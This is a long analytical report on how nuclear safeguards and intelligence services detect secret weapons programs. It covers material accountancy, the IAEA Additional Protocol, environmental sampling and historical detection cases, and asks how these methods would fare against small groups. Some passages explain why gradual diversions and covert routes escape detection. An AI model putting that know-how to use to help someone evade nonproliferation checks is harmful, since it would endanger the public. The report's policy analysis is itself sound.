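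If the state took only 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so the annual balance would be almost useless for detecting a theft of that size.

Cochran concludes that a state with a plant this large could take one significant quantity about every month without being caught, unless somebody informed on it. At a pilot plant a tenth of the size, taking that much undetected would require about a year. Both estimates are based only on the material balance, and a real diversion would also have to get past the cameras and other checks.

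Large discrepancies do occur. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that, over about 25 years, the measured plutonium at its smaller Tokai plant had fallen 206 kg short of the expected amount. Nobody showed that any of it had been diverted. Poor estimates of what was in the fuel and losses into waste are ordinary causes of such a gap, but one this large could also have concealed a diversion, and the accounting records weren't enough to determine the cause.

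### Drawing up the balance more often

Near-real-time accountancy is meant to solve this problem. The operator uses instruments in the tanks and pipes to estimate the stock while the plant is running, and draws up a balance every few days or weeks instead of waiting for the annual inventory.

If the same plant runs for 50 weeks a year, 160 kg of plutonium passes through each week. A 1% error is then 1.6 kg, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 4.7 kg, well under one significant quantity. With 50 balances a year, a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms annually. But inspectors could set the alarm to go off wrongly only once in a thousand weeks and still have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 7 kg.

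This works against a state that takes the material all at once, which the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion, but much less well against a state that takes a little at a time. A state that takes 8 kg over 50 weeks takes 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error.

Inspectors can add up the weekly balances, but how much this helps depends on the type of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out, so the error for the year is about 11 kg, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of about 33 kg, or four significant quantities. If one badly calibrated instrument reads 1% too high every week, the errors don't cancel, and the loss they would have a 90% chance of detecting is again 234 kg. Most plants presumably fall between these two cases.

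The weekly calculation also overstates how well the method works, because it leaves out the error in estimating how much material is in the tanks and pipes while they are in use. That error may well be larger than the error in measuring a week's flow.

At a big plant, inspectors therefore rely heavily on surveillance to make up for the limits of the material balance. Even a small amount of plutonium has to leave the building by some route, so inspectors can watch the exits, monitor tank levels with their own instruments and check that nobody has added a pipe. These measures can show that something has left even when the balance can't show how much. But they cover only the routes inspectors have thought of.

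### When the books balance anyway

Accountancy has another weakness at uranium enrichment plants. If an operator feeds in unrecorded uranium and takes out an unrecorded product, the omissions cancel and the balance looks normal.

Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist quoted by Cochran, thought this was a real possibility at centrifuge plants making low-enriched uranium. The IAEA couldn't verify a plant's enrichment capacity, so an operator could understate it and make extra material after the inspectors' monthly visit. Miller was much less worried about an operator secretly making highly enriched uranium in a declared plant. Since 1995, inspectors have collected dust from surfaces near the centrifuges, and a few particles can reveal the enrichment level. Because this test doesn't depend on quantities, it can detect highly enriched uranium that a material balance would miss.

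This account is two decades old, and inspection methods have changed since. But the general point still holds, because inspectors can use accountancy to detect missing material only if someone had recorded it.

### Are the goals too lax?

Cochran, who was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that a state needs far less material to build a bomb than the IAEA assumes. He thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. If he is right, a state could divert enough for several bombs without reaching the amount that inspections are designed to detect.

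He also finds it puzzling that inspectors have a month to notice the loss of plutonium metal when the IAEA itself thinks a state could turn it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He adds that even the one-month goal is optimistic, because a lack of money and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent than planned. A ten-day goal would still leave too little time to respond, because the agency's staff have to write a report, its Board has to consider it, and the UN Security Council has to act.

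The main defense of these figures is that the advisory group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Nobody claimed that 7 kg of plutonium is safe. Planners need some number to decide how many cans to open and how often to visit, and a smaller number requires more inspection. In the store with 500 cans, if a significant quantity were 1 kg, a thief would have to empty only one can, and inspectors would have to check 450 cans instead of 125 for the same 90% chance of detecting the theft.

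There is also a case for the long detection times. A government that diverts material needs its secret workshops ready beforehand, and any of them might be discovered. It also can't be sure that the next inspection will miss the diversion. The model agreement relies on the fear of being caught as well as on detection itself.

The defense that the significant quantity is only a planning figure is weaker than it sounds, because the quantity also affects which discrepancies inspectors have to pursue. Under IAEA rules, they fully meet their goal at a plant only if they resolve every anomaly of one significant quantity or more.

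At a large reprocessing plant, however, lowering the significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg would achieve almost nothing. The error in the annual balance would still be 80 kg, counted as 80 significant quantities instead of ten. Cochran would go further than tighter goals and allow states without nuclear weapons no enrichment plants, no reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger, and less than one significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

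Whether that is worth the political trouble is a separate question, since the treaty promises these states peaceful nuclear technology. But Cochran is largely right on the technical point. For material that a state could use within days, accountancy is better at establishing that a diversion happened than at giving anyone time to stop it. The goals are much easier to defend for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, because a state would need months to use them and inspectors can count most of the items.

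### The present effort, and the cost of 100,000 laboratories

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors had covered more than 1,400 facilities in the previous year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency reached conclusions about 179 states.

The amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards is growing faster than the number of days the agency spends in the field. An IAEA booklet from 2020 lists 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards and 13,612 days in the field. By 2023 there were 235,939 significant quantities, 11% more, and 14,302 days, 5% more. Massimo Aparo, who runs the agency's safeguards department, said in the IAEA summary for 2024 that with more countries turning to nuclear power, "our workload will only keep growing".

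The agency copes partly by doing less in states with little or no nuclear material. Many of these states have a small quantities protocol, which simplifies their reporting and inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that the original version of the protocol was a weakness in the system. The agency no longer draws conclusions about states that still use that version, of which there were 15 in 2024.

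In 2023, the agency had €162 million for safeguards in its regular budget and another €28 million in extra contributions, to cover 1,367 facilities and other locations. That is about €139,000 per site, which gives an estimate of what the same effort would cost elsewhere.

| | IAEA safeguards, 2023 | Same effort per site for 100,000 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,367 | 100,000 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 1.05 million |
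| Staff | 848 | 62,000 |
| Annual cost | €190 million | €13.9 billion |

These are averages, and an ordinary laboratory might need less. If each laboratory cost a quarter as much, the total would be about €3.5 billion a year.

Either sum is large for an international agency but possible for rich governments. Recruiting 62,000 qualified people would probably be harder than raising the money. But even a fully staffed inspectorate could use its ten days per laboratory for accountancy only if the laboratory had material to account for.

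### Accountancy against small groups

Accountancy requires a material that can be counted, a known amount that matters and an operator who keeps books. All three conditions hold in case A, where a group wants to build a nuclear bomb. The inspectors' task is easier than with a state in one respect, because the operator and the government usually want to find out if a group has stolen plutonium and so have no reason to falsify the records. But the measurement error is just as large, and if an employee removed small amounts from a reprocessing plant, the loss could be hard to detect from the balance.

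The timeliness goals also matter less for theft by a group. They are based on how quickly a state with everything prepared could turn the material into a bomb, and a group would probably need much longer. A month's delay in detecting the theft might therefore leave time to act, provided the police could work out who had taken the material. Inspectors don't face that problem when a state diverts material, because they already know whose plant it came from.

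The larger gap is that the IAEA doesn't count most of the material a thief would want, because most of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium belongs to states with nuclear weapons. In the five of these states that the treaty recognizes, the agency checks only selected facilities, and in India, Israel and Pakistan it checks only particular facilities and items. Each government accounts for and guards the rest itself.

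Much less of the method would work in case B. If the weapon needs an unusual chemical, a factory can weigh what comes in and what goes out, and a shortfall would suggest that some had been diverted. If it needs made-to-order DNA, an inspector could check the seller's records but couldn't draw up a balance, because biological material can be copied and grown. A laboratory could pass on a sample and still have as much as its books required. Sales records would help investigators find a buyer, but they wouldn't reveal that anything was missing.

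In both cases, a destructive discovery would also have no established significant quantity. The advisory group could set one for plutonium because physicists had known for decades roughly how much a bomb takes.

Accountancy cannot work in case C, because people buy ordinary goods without recording what they do with them. A missing kilogram of something sold in hardware shops also has many innocent explanations.

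## How do inspectors look for facilities that a state has not declared?

Inspectors can use material accountancy to check what a state has reported, but not to find what it left out. They call a declaration correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it covers all the nuclear material that the state must declare. If a state reports 100 kg of uranium and inspectors find that 100 kg, but the state has another 50 kg in a warehouse that it never mentioned, the declaration is correct but not complete.

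For about two decades after the first comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors concentrated on correctness, meaning whether the material a state declared was accurately reported, as Mayhew explains in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020). In its first annual report on safeguards, covering 1976, the IAEA concluded that none of the 40 states it had inspected had diverted a significant quantity of "safeguarded nuclear material". That conclusion covered only material the inspectors knew about, and the agency used much the same wording until 1991.

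### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad without finding anything missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave them far stronger powers than any ordinary safeguards agreement. They discovered that Iraq had worked on enriching uranium with magnets, centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods, and had separated a little plutonium in a laboratory. Some of this work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had found the program.

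The old system sent inspectors where the declared material was, so they spent much of their time in countries with large civilian industries, such as Japan and West Germany, and little in Iraq, which had a small declared stock. In its statement for 1991, the IAEA acknowledged that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared sites.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement did not take effect until 1992. It then reported separating plutonium once, in 1990, and obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples to check this account.

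Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so inspectors can work out when plutonium was separated by measuring how much has built up since. After one year, there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years there are about 16. The North Korean samples had several different ages, which suggested that the country had separated plutonium at least three times. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

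Inspectors could tell from the samples that North Korea's account was wrong, but not whether it was hiding grams or kilograms. To find out, they wanted to visit two suspected waste sites, one of which the United States had spotted in satellite images. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a power it had formally used three times before 1992, always at declared locations. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT.

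### The Additional Protocol

Both cases raised the question of whether inspectors had the right to look for undeclared material. The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, so Mayhew argues that the IAEA always had the authority to check that states had declared everything but neglected to use it. The IAEA's Board confirmed in February 1992 that the agreements cover undeclared material too. But the model agreement gave inspectors almost no procedures for finding such material except special inspections, and requesting one comes close to publicly accusing the state.

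From 1993 the agency's staff worked out which improvements they could make under existing agreements and which needed new legal authority. The Board approved the first group in 1995. The second became the voluntary Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

The Protocol requires a state to report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts or doing certain kinds of enrichment research. The state must also report its uranium mines, its exports of specialized nuclear equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take samples at locations the state hasn't declared.

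Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha. It could have lied, but inspectors could have asked to enter one of them the same day. Because such visits are routine, the agency can make them without accusing anyone.

A government can still shut inspectors out. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it could exercise its safeguards rights effectively in Iran only at the Bushehr power plant.

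### Swipes and satellite images

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs only a few trillionths of a gram, but a laboratory can measure its isotopes. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 60% must have come from an enrichment plant. The IAEA can send samples to its own laboratory near Vienna or to others in a network of 26, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The network includes laboratories in Russia, China and the United States, which makes it harder for an accused government to blame one rival's scientists.

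Swipes can show that uranium was present, but not necessarily who enriched it or where. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later judged that this explained most of them. Dating the particles would help in such disputes, but laboratories are still developing the technique for uranium, whose decay products build up much more slowly than americium does in plutonium.

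The traces can also last for years. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran still had no credible technical explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the agency believed had belonged to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. Partly because of intelligence tips, inspectors took samples at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, in 2019 and 2020, more than fifteen years after the program had apparently ended.

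Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to look by showing new buildings, power lines, unusual security fences or signs of digging. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, but no satellite can show what is happening inside a building. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025 and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua. The sample count probably includes nuclear material as well as swipes.

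### Judging the country as a whole

The IAEA combines all this information under its state-level concept. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines this as applying safeguards with a state's nuclear activities and capabilities considered "as a whole". A team of specialists examines how that particular country could get material for a bomb and tries to cover each route, instead of inspecting each plant by a fixed checklist.

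Suppose a country has power reactors but no declared reprocessing plant. It could divert spent fuel from a declared reactor and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. Inspectors can look for the diversion with nuclear material accountancy and for the secret plant with satellite images, trade data and visits. If, to use invented figures, they had an 80% chance of detecting the diversion and an independent 30% chance of detecting the plant, they would have an 86% chance of detecting at least one. If the country instead used an entirely secret route with three steps, each with an independent 30% chance of detection, the inspectors' chance of detecting at least one step would fall to 66%. This is why a state might avoid using its declared plants altogether.

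The team also estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA groups routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and puts the most effort into short routes that involve sensitive material.

If a state has the Protocol in force, the team can work toward the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency must be confident enough that the state's declarations are correct and complete, and it must have found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. For other states, the agency can vouch only for declared material.

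The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to the EU (2026). The Egyptian news site elbalad.news gives figures for all 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

| Position at the end of 2025 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
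| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| No Protocol in force | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| No Protocol, original small quantities protocol | 11 | No conclusion |

That leaves Iran, where the agency couldn't reach a conclusion about the material it had previously declared at several plants.

For more than 100 countries, the IAEA gives no assurance that secret nuclear work is absent. Most of them have little nuclear industry in which to hide it. At the end of 2019, 77 of the 106 countries in this position had small quantities protocols, according to figures in Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*. The number of states that do get this assurance, through what the agency calls the broader conclusion, has grown slowly from 69 in 2019. A state can lose it through no fault of its own. The EU says the agency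 again couldn't draw the conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from checking some of its material.

### The dispute over discretion

The concept caused little public argument until 2012, when several member states, most prominently Russia, objected to it. Russian diplomats complained that the agency's staff had developed the concept without the members' approval, and that it would let inspectors treat countries differently for political reasons or on the word of a rival's intelligence service. In September 2012 the members asked the Director General for a report.

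The Director General's August 2013 report on the state-level concept raised further questions, so IAEA staff held six technical meetings with member states and published the longer Supplementary Document a year later. The IAEA replied that the concept gave it no new rights and put no new duties on states. It promised to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, to consult each state and to keep nuclear material accountancy at the core of its work. It added that only 53 states had customized plans by then.

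These assurances answered the legal objection better than the objection about discretion. Bytchkov and Cooley, a Russian and an American safeguards specialist, support the concept but note that the results depend on each team's judgment of what a country could build and how quickly. They also question how objectively anyone can score a factor such as a government's cooperation. The plans are internal documents that even the state concerned can't read. Bytchkov and Cooley had found no independent assessment of how well they work.

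The IAEA has since made the judgments more consistent. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, with standard processing times that every team can use. By mid-2025 the agency had used this method to write or revise plans for 45 states. All 45 already had the broader conclusion, so it hasn't yet applied the improved method to the countries it knows least about. The plans are still confidential, partly for a good reason, since a government that could read its own plan would know which routes inspectors watch least.

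It is difficult for inspectors to look for secret plants without treating states somewhat unequally. The old approach applied the same rules to every declared facility, and Iraq benefited from it.

### Who is outside

In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. They included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Some have political reasons. Egypt, for example, is unwilling to accept more inspection while Israel stays outside the NPT.

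Small quantities protocols create another gap. They are meant for states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The original version suspends the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks there, so the agency has to trust the state's claim to qualify. The 2005 version restores both the duty and the right, and 86 states had adopted it by June 2025. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol until the year before that, although it had been building a research reactor for years.

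### Looking for a laboratory that no government knows about

In case A, a group trying to build a nuclear bomb would probably use stolen material, so it would need no enrichment plant or reactor that a satellite could photograph. Swipes could help police confirm what a workshop had been used for, and perhaps where the material came from, but someone would first have to find the workshop. The Protocol allows wide-area sampling if the Board approves it, but a workshop handling a few kilograms of metal would release far less material than a plant processing tonnes.

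The IAEA's right of access is also of little use against small groups. Its inspectors have to request access from a government, whose own police can already search a building without the agency's help. A government's declaration could be complete by the agency's standards while a group unknown to the government worked in the country. A group might also choose a country with no nuclear industry, where inspectors have the least reason to go.

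In case B, the agency's analysis of trade data could be a useful model because orders for unusual goods might reveal a buyer. But an analyst studying a state looks for purchases that together suggest a nuclear program, and a group might place only one or two orders. Swipes would help only if the weapon left a trace that ordinary laboratories don't. With a destructive discovery, nobody would know in advance what to test for.

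In case C, there is neither a telltale particle nor a suspicious order, and a satellite image would show an ordinary building.

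## How often have intelligence services found secret weapons programs in time?

Inspectors can't ask to visit a secret site until they know where it is, and they often learn that from an intelligence service. Intelligence services have usually known that a country was building up its nuclear technology well before it had a bomb. They have been much worse at predicting when a country would test one. They also learned the truth about the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs years late.

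A service finds a program in time if other governments can still act before the first weapon is ready, for example by negotiating, imposing sanctions or bombing the site. The table applies that test to ten well-known cases. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Begun | Found | How | Could others still act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | 1943 | September 1949, after the first test | A US aircraft collected radioactive dust | No |
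| Israel's reactor at Dimona | About 1955 | Late 1960 | Photographs and reports from visitors | Yes, but Israel still built bombs |
| India's first test | 1972 | May 1974, after the test | India announced it | Not before the test |
| Soviet biological program (Biopreparat) | 1973 | Suspected from 1980, confirmed in 1989 | An anthrax outbreak, then a defector | Too late to prevent weapons |
| Iraq's biological program | 1985 | Admitted in 1995 | Import records, then a defector | Too late to prevent weapons, but inspectors destroyed the main plant |
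| India's second round of tests | 1998 | May 1998, after the first blasts | India announced them | No |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | Made public in 2002 | Iranian exiles named the site | Yes, the main halls were still empty |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | Yes, Israel destroyed it before it ran |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | Made public in 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | Yes, it had no centrifuges yet |
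| Iraq's supposed weapons | No active program | "Found" in 2002 | Misread purchases and a lying informant | False alarm that led to war |

Other governments still had time to act in four of the seven real nuclear cases and in neither of the biological ones. These are famous cases, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often intelligence services succeed overall.

### Missed tests

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American officials had expected. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies had put the most probable date at 1953. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never succeed.

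According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton thinks the United States judged the German bomb program correctly because Groves ran a highly centralized intelligence effort, and misjudged the Soviet program because the effort against the Soviet Union lacked that centralization. But Groves's own prediction of when the Soviets would have a bomb was wrong by about 16 years, so poor organization can't have been the whole problem.

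India's nuclear program surprised Western governments twice. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass 2021) uses declassified files to compare American, British and West German intelligence assessments of the program. In 1969 British intelligence told ministers it could give at least six months' warning of a full-scale test, but added that India might conceal preparations for a mere demonstration. In August 1972 American analysts put the odds that India would test a device within several years and call it peaceful at "roughly even". Their attention then drifted, and they gave no warning before India tested a device in May 1974 and called it peaceful.

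Part of the trouble was that analysts in both countries assumed India wouldn't use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied under safeguards, although Indian officials had said openly that a peaceful explosion would break no agreement. British analysts considered that India might cheat, but they cut that passage from their assessment before sending it to their allies. The American post-mortem found that a few reports had hinted at India's intentions, but analysts gave them little attention. The people collecting intelligence assumed that "the other guy was primarily responsible" for finding firm evidence.

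After missing India's test, US intelligence overcorrected. In October 1974 it judged that India would probably build nuclear weapons and might have started already, but India didn't decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at the same desert site, and India postponed its test after Washington protested. Indian engineers later did much of the work at night, and the tests of May 1998 surprised American intelligence, even though the new ruling party had campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear power. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, concluded that analysts had wrongly expected Indian politicians to behave as American ones would.

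### Warnings that changed little

Timely intelligence is not always enough to stop a weapons program. Sokolski (2019), writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that when governments fail to act effectively against a nuclear program, a lack of timely intelligence is rarely the reason. Israel's reactor at Dimona supports his argument. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States found the reactor more than five years after Israel had secretly committed to the project. That was several years before Israel had a bomb. American presidents pressed Israel to accept visits to the site, but Israel still built nuclear weapons.

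The response to intelligence can depend on which government has it, as it did with Syria's reactor. In 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from inside a building in Syria's eastern desert. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. President George W. Bush proposed diplomacy instead of bombing the reactor, and Israel destroyed it that September.

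### Three scores that disagree

Abbot Smith, who worked on American intelligence estimates, complained that audiences always asked him for a score. He admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Scholars have since produced several conflicting scores for nuclear programs.

Montgomery, the political scientist who doubts that new technologies will spread nuclear weapons, published the best-known of these studies, *Misestimation*, with Adam Mount in 2014. They examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and assessed whether American intelligence estimates of each program's progress were too high, too low or about right. The 2006 conference version, *Misunderestimation*, reports that estimates were too high much more often than they were too low or correct. According to *Weapons grade*,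 Koch's 2010 magazine profile of Montgomery, the United States overestimated what the country could do in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions, and found that policy mattered most. Montgomery's example in the profile is North Korea. American warnings about a secret enrichment program there grew more ominous in the early 2000s, just as relations soured, and Montgomery thought the evidence for a developed program was weak. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. An estimate can therefore look too high for years and then look much better, though the centrifuges don't prove that the 2002 warnings were right about the timing.

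Bollfrass got nearly the opposite result. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong about half the time. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and calls Iraq in 2003 a major exception.

The studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount judged each country's program as a whole, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates. If a service wrote 20 reports on a country and exaggerated in two, it could score 90% by the second method and still be judged alarmist by the first. The results also depend on the period studied. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80%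 of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures.

An intelligence service can also score high on accuracy without ever finding a secret program. Suppose it assesses 100 countries, five of which have secret programs. If it says "no program" every time, it is right 95% of the time and misses all five. Accuracy figures therefore can't show what share of secret programs a service would catch.

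The Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group, uses a much harsher test and argues that American intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear. That claim is too strong, because the US Secretary of State announced about two weeks before China's first test in 1964 that one might be near. But the claim is closer to the truth about test dates than Bollfrass's 90% might suggest.

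### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear part. After the invasion in March 2003, a survey team of more than a thousand people found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

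One piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department's experts thought they were better suited to something else, and they turned out to be for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mostly from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

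Analysts also had good reason to distrust Iraq, which had hidden its nuclear and biological work before. Bollfrass notes that Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, even when it had nothing to hide.

### What gave programs away

Satellites detect construction better than other signs of a weapons program, but they can't always show what a building is for. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building before 2007 without recognizing it as a reactor, because Syria had enclosed the reactor in plain walls and a roof. Bollfrass describes a similar case in Argentina, which began building a secret enrichment plant in 1978. About a dozen people knew of the whole project. According to a former Argentine official, an American attaché asked to see the site after satellites photographed it, and his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a staged tour. Argentina's president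 announced the plant in 1983. Bollfrass thinks it probably wasn't meant for weapons.

Emissions are harder to disguise. A nuclear explosion in the air spreads dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, and a running reactor gives off heat. But both signs come late in a weapons program. Dust revealed the Soviet bomb only after it had been tested successfully, and Syria's reactor gave off no heat because it had never started.

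Purchases gave inspectors their best evidence against Iraq's biological program. In 1995 they found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. But analysts can easily misread a purchase, as they did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. In Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that intelligence assessments were typically less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports, although such programs should be easier to track.

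People inside a program can explain what a building or a shipment is for. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet institute, did this for the British in 1989. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over many documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents. But relying on one such source is risky, because a source can lie, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did when he claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons labs.

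Bollfrass also found that tougher IAEA inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence, even when the inspectors checked only declared sites. Analysts used what the inspectors saw, and the United States sent the agency leads about Argentina. Analysts also learned from governments' refusals to make commitments, such as India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could infer that India wanted to keep its options open, but not when it would use them.

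More information about a government's intentions, however, didn't reliably improve the estimates. Analysts usually described a country's current equipment accurately but misjudged what its leaders would decide, perhaps because the leaders didn't yet know.

### Why the biological programs stayed hidden for longer

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the treaty banning biological weapons. Officially it was a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medical products. According to Ken Alibek, a senior manager who left for the United States in 1992, it employed more than 30,000 people.

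The outside world got one big clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. When Pasechnik defected ten years later, he gave the British and Americans enough detail to confront Mikhail Gorbachev privately. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

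Iraq hid its biological weapons program under much closer scrutiny. UN inspectors uncovered its nuclear program in 1991 but couldn't get it to admit until July 1995 that it had made biological agents for weapons. The main plant that produced them, Al Hakam, wasn't bombed in the 1991 war because foreign governments didn't know what it was. Inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

In the table, foreigners took between two and six years to find a secret nuclear plant, and 10 and 16 years to establish the truth about the two biological programs. Two cases are a small sample, but the longer delay isn't surprising, since the equipment for a biological program can pass for a vaccine maker's and the building gives off no unusual heat or radiation. Staff can also destroy the stock and grow it again later, so inspectors who arrive with a tip may find nothing. In the Soviet case there were no inspectors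 to send.

### The programs nobody found

The record includes only programs that were eventually discovered or admitted to, so it makes detection look easier than it is. Short programs, including those a country soon abandoned, are especially likely to be missing. If intelligence services had a 10% chance of finding a program in each year that it ran, they would find 65% of those that lasted ten years and only 19% of those that lasted two.

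Other biases make the services look worse. Bollfrass points out that parliamentary inquiries and journalists investigate failures rather than routine competence. Services also keep some successes secret to protect their sources. Nobody can say which effect is larger, but the programs missing from the record matter more for predicting how services would do against small groups, because those groups' projects would probably be short.

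Governments have also disclosed some of what intelligence services did not know. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear bombs, and inspectors could then check its records. A small group that abandons its program is unlikely to disclose it or open its records.

### Too many suspects

Even well-funded intelligence services can watch only a few targets closely. The American post-mortem on the failure to anticipate India's first nuclear test listed "inadequate priority" among the causes, even though India was one of perhaps a dozen countries worth worrying about. An agency with 100 analysts could assign ten to each of ten programs. With a thousand suspect groups, each analyst would have to cover ten, spending about 22 working days a year on each. Physical surveillance takes even more people. If following one person around the clock takes 20 officers, following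 a thousand takes 20,000.

Domestic security services already have this problem. In 2017 Britain's MI5 had about 3,000 people under active investigation and had closed its cases on roughly 20,000 more. The man who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena that May was one of the 20,000.

A longer list also makes each judgment worse. If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example of 100,000 laboratories, analysts learn to expect the next one to be false. They would then probably treat the real warning as the Americans treated the reports from India. Miller's analysts improved because they assessed the same countries repeatedly and could see where they had gone wrong. Most groups would appear only once, so analysts would have much less chance to learn from their mistakes.

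### What a small group would still leave behind

A small group doesn't need a power line or a reactor building, makes no diplomatic commitments for analysts to study, and has few staff who might defect. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees throughout the 16 years before Pasechnik left, it kept its secret through 480,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a group of five working for two years would have about a one in 48,000 chance of producing such a defector.

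That figure is too pessimistic for small groups, because few Soviet employees could travel abroad and many didn't know what their work was for. A member of a small group can go to the police, and so can a brother, landlord or colleague. Police can also persuade a member to inform, or send in an officer posing as a recruit.

Analysts watching states could usually see the equipment but had to guess at the intention. A small group's intentions may be easier to detect than its equipment, because people who want to kill on a large scale sometimes say so to friends or online, while their laboratory looks like any other. Monitoring communications and recruitment can therefore reveal a group that satellites would miss, but it will also flag many people who talk about mass killing and would never attempt it.

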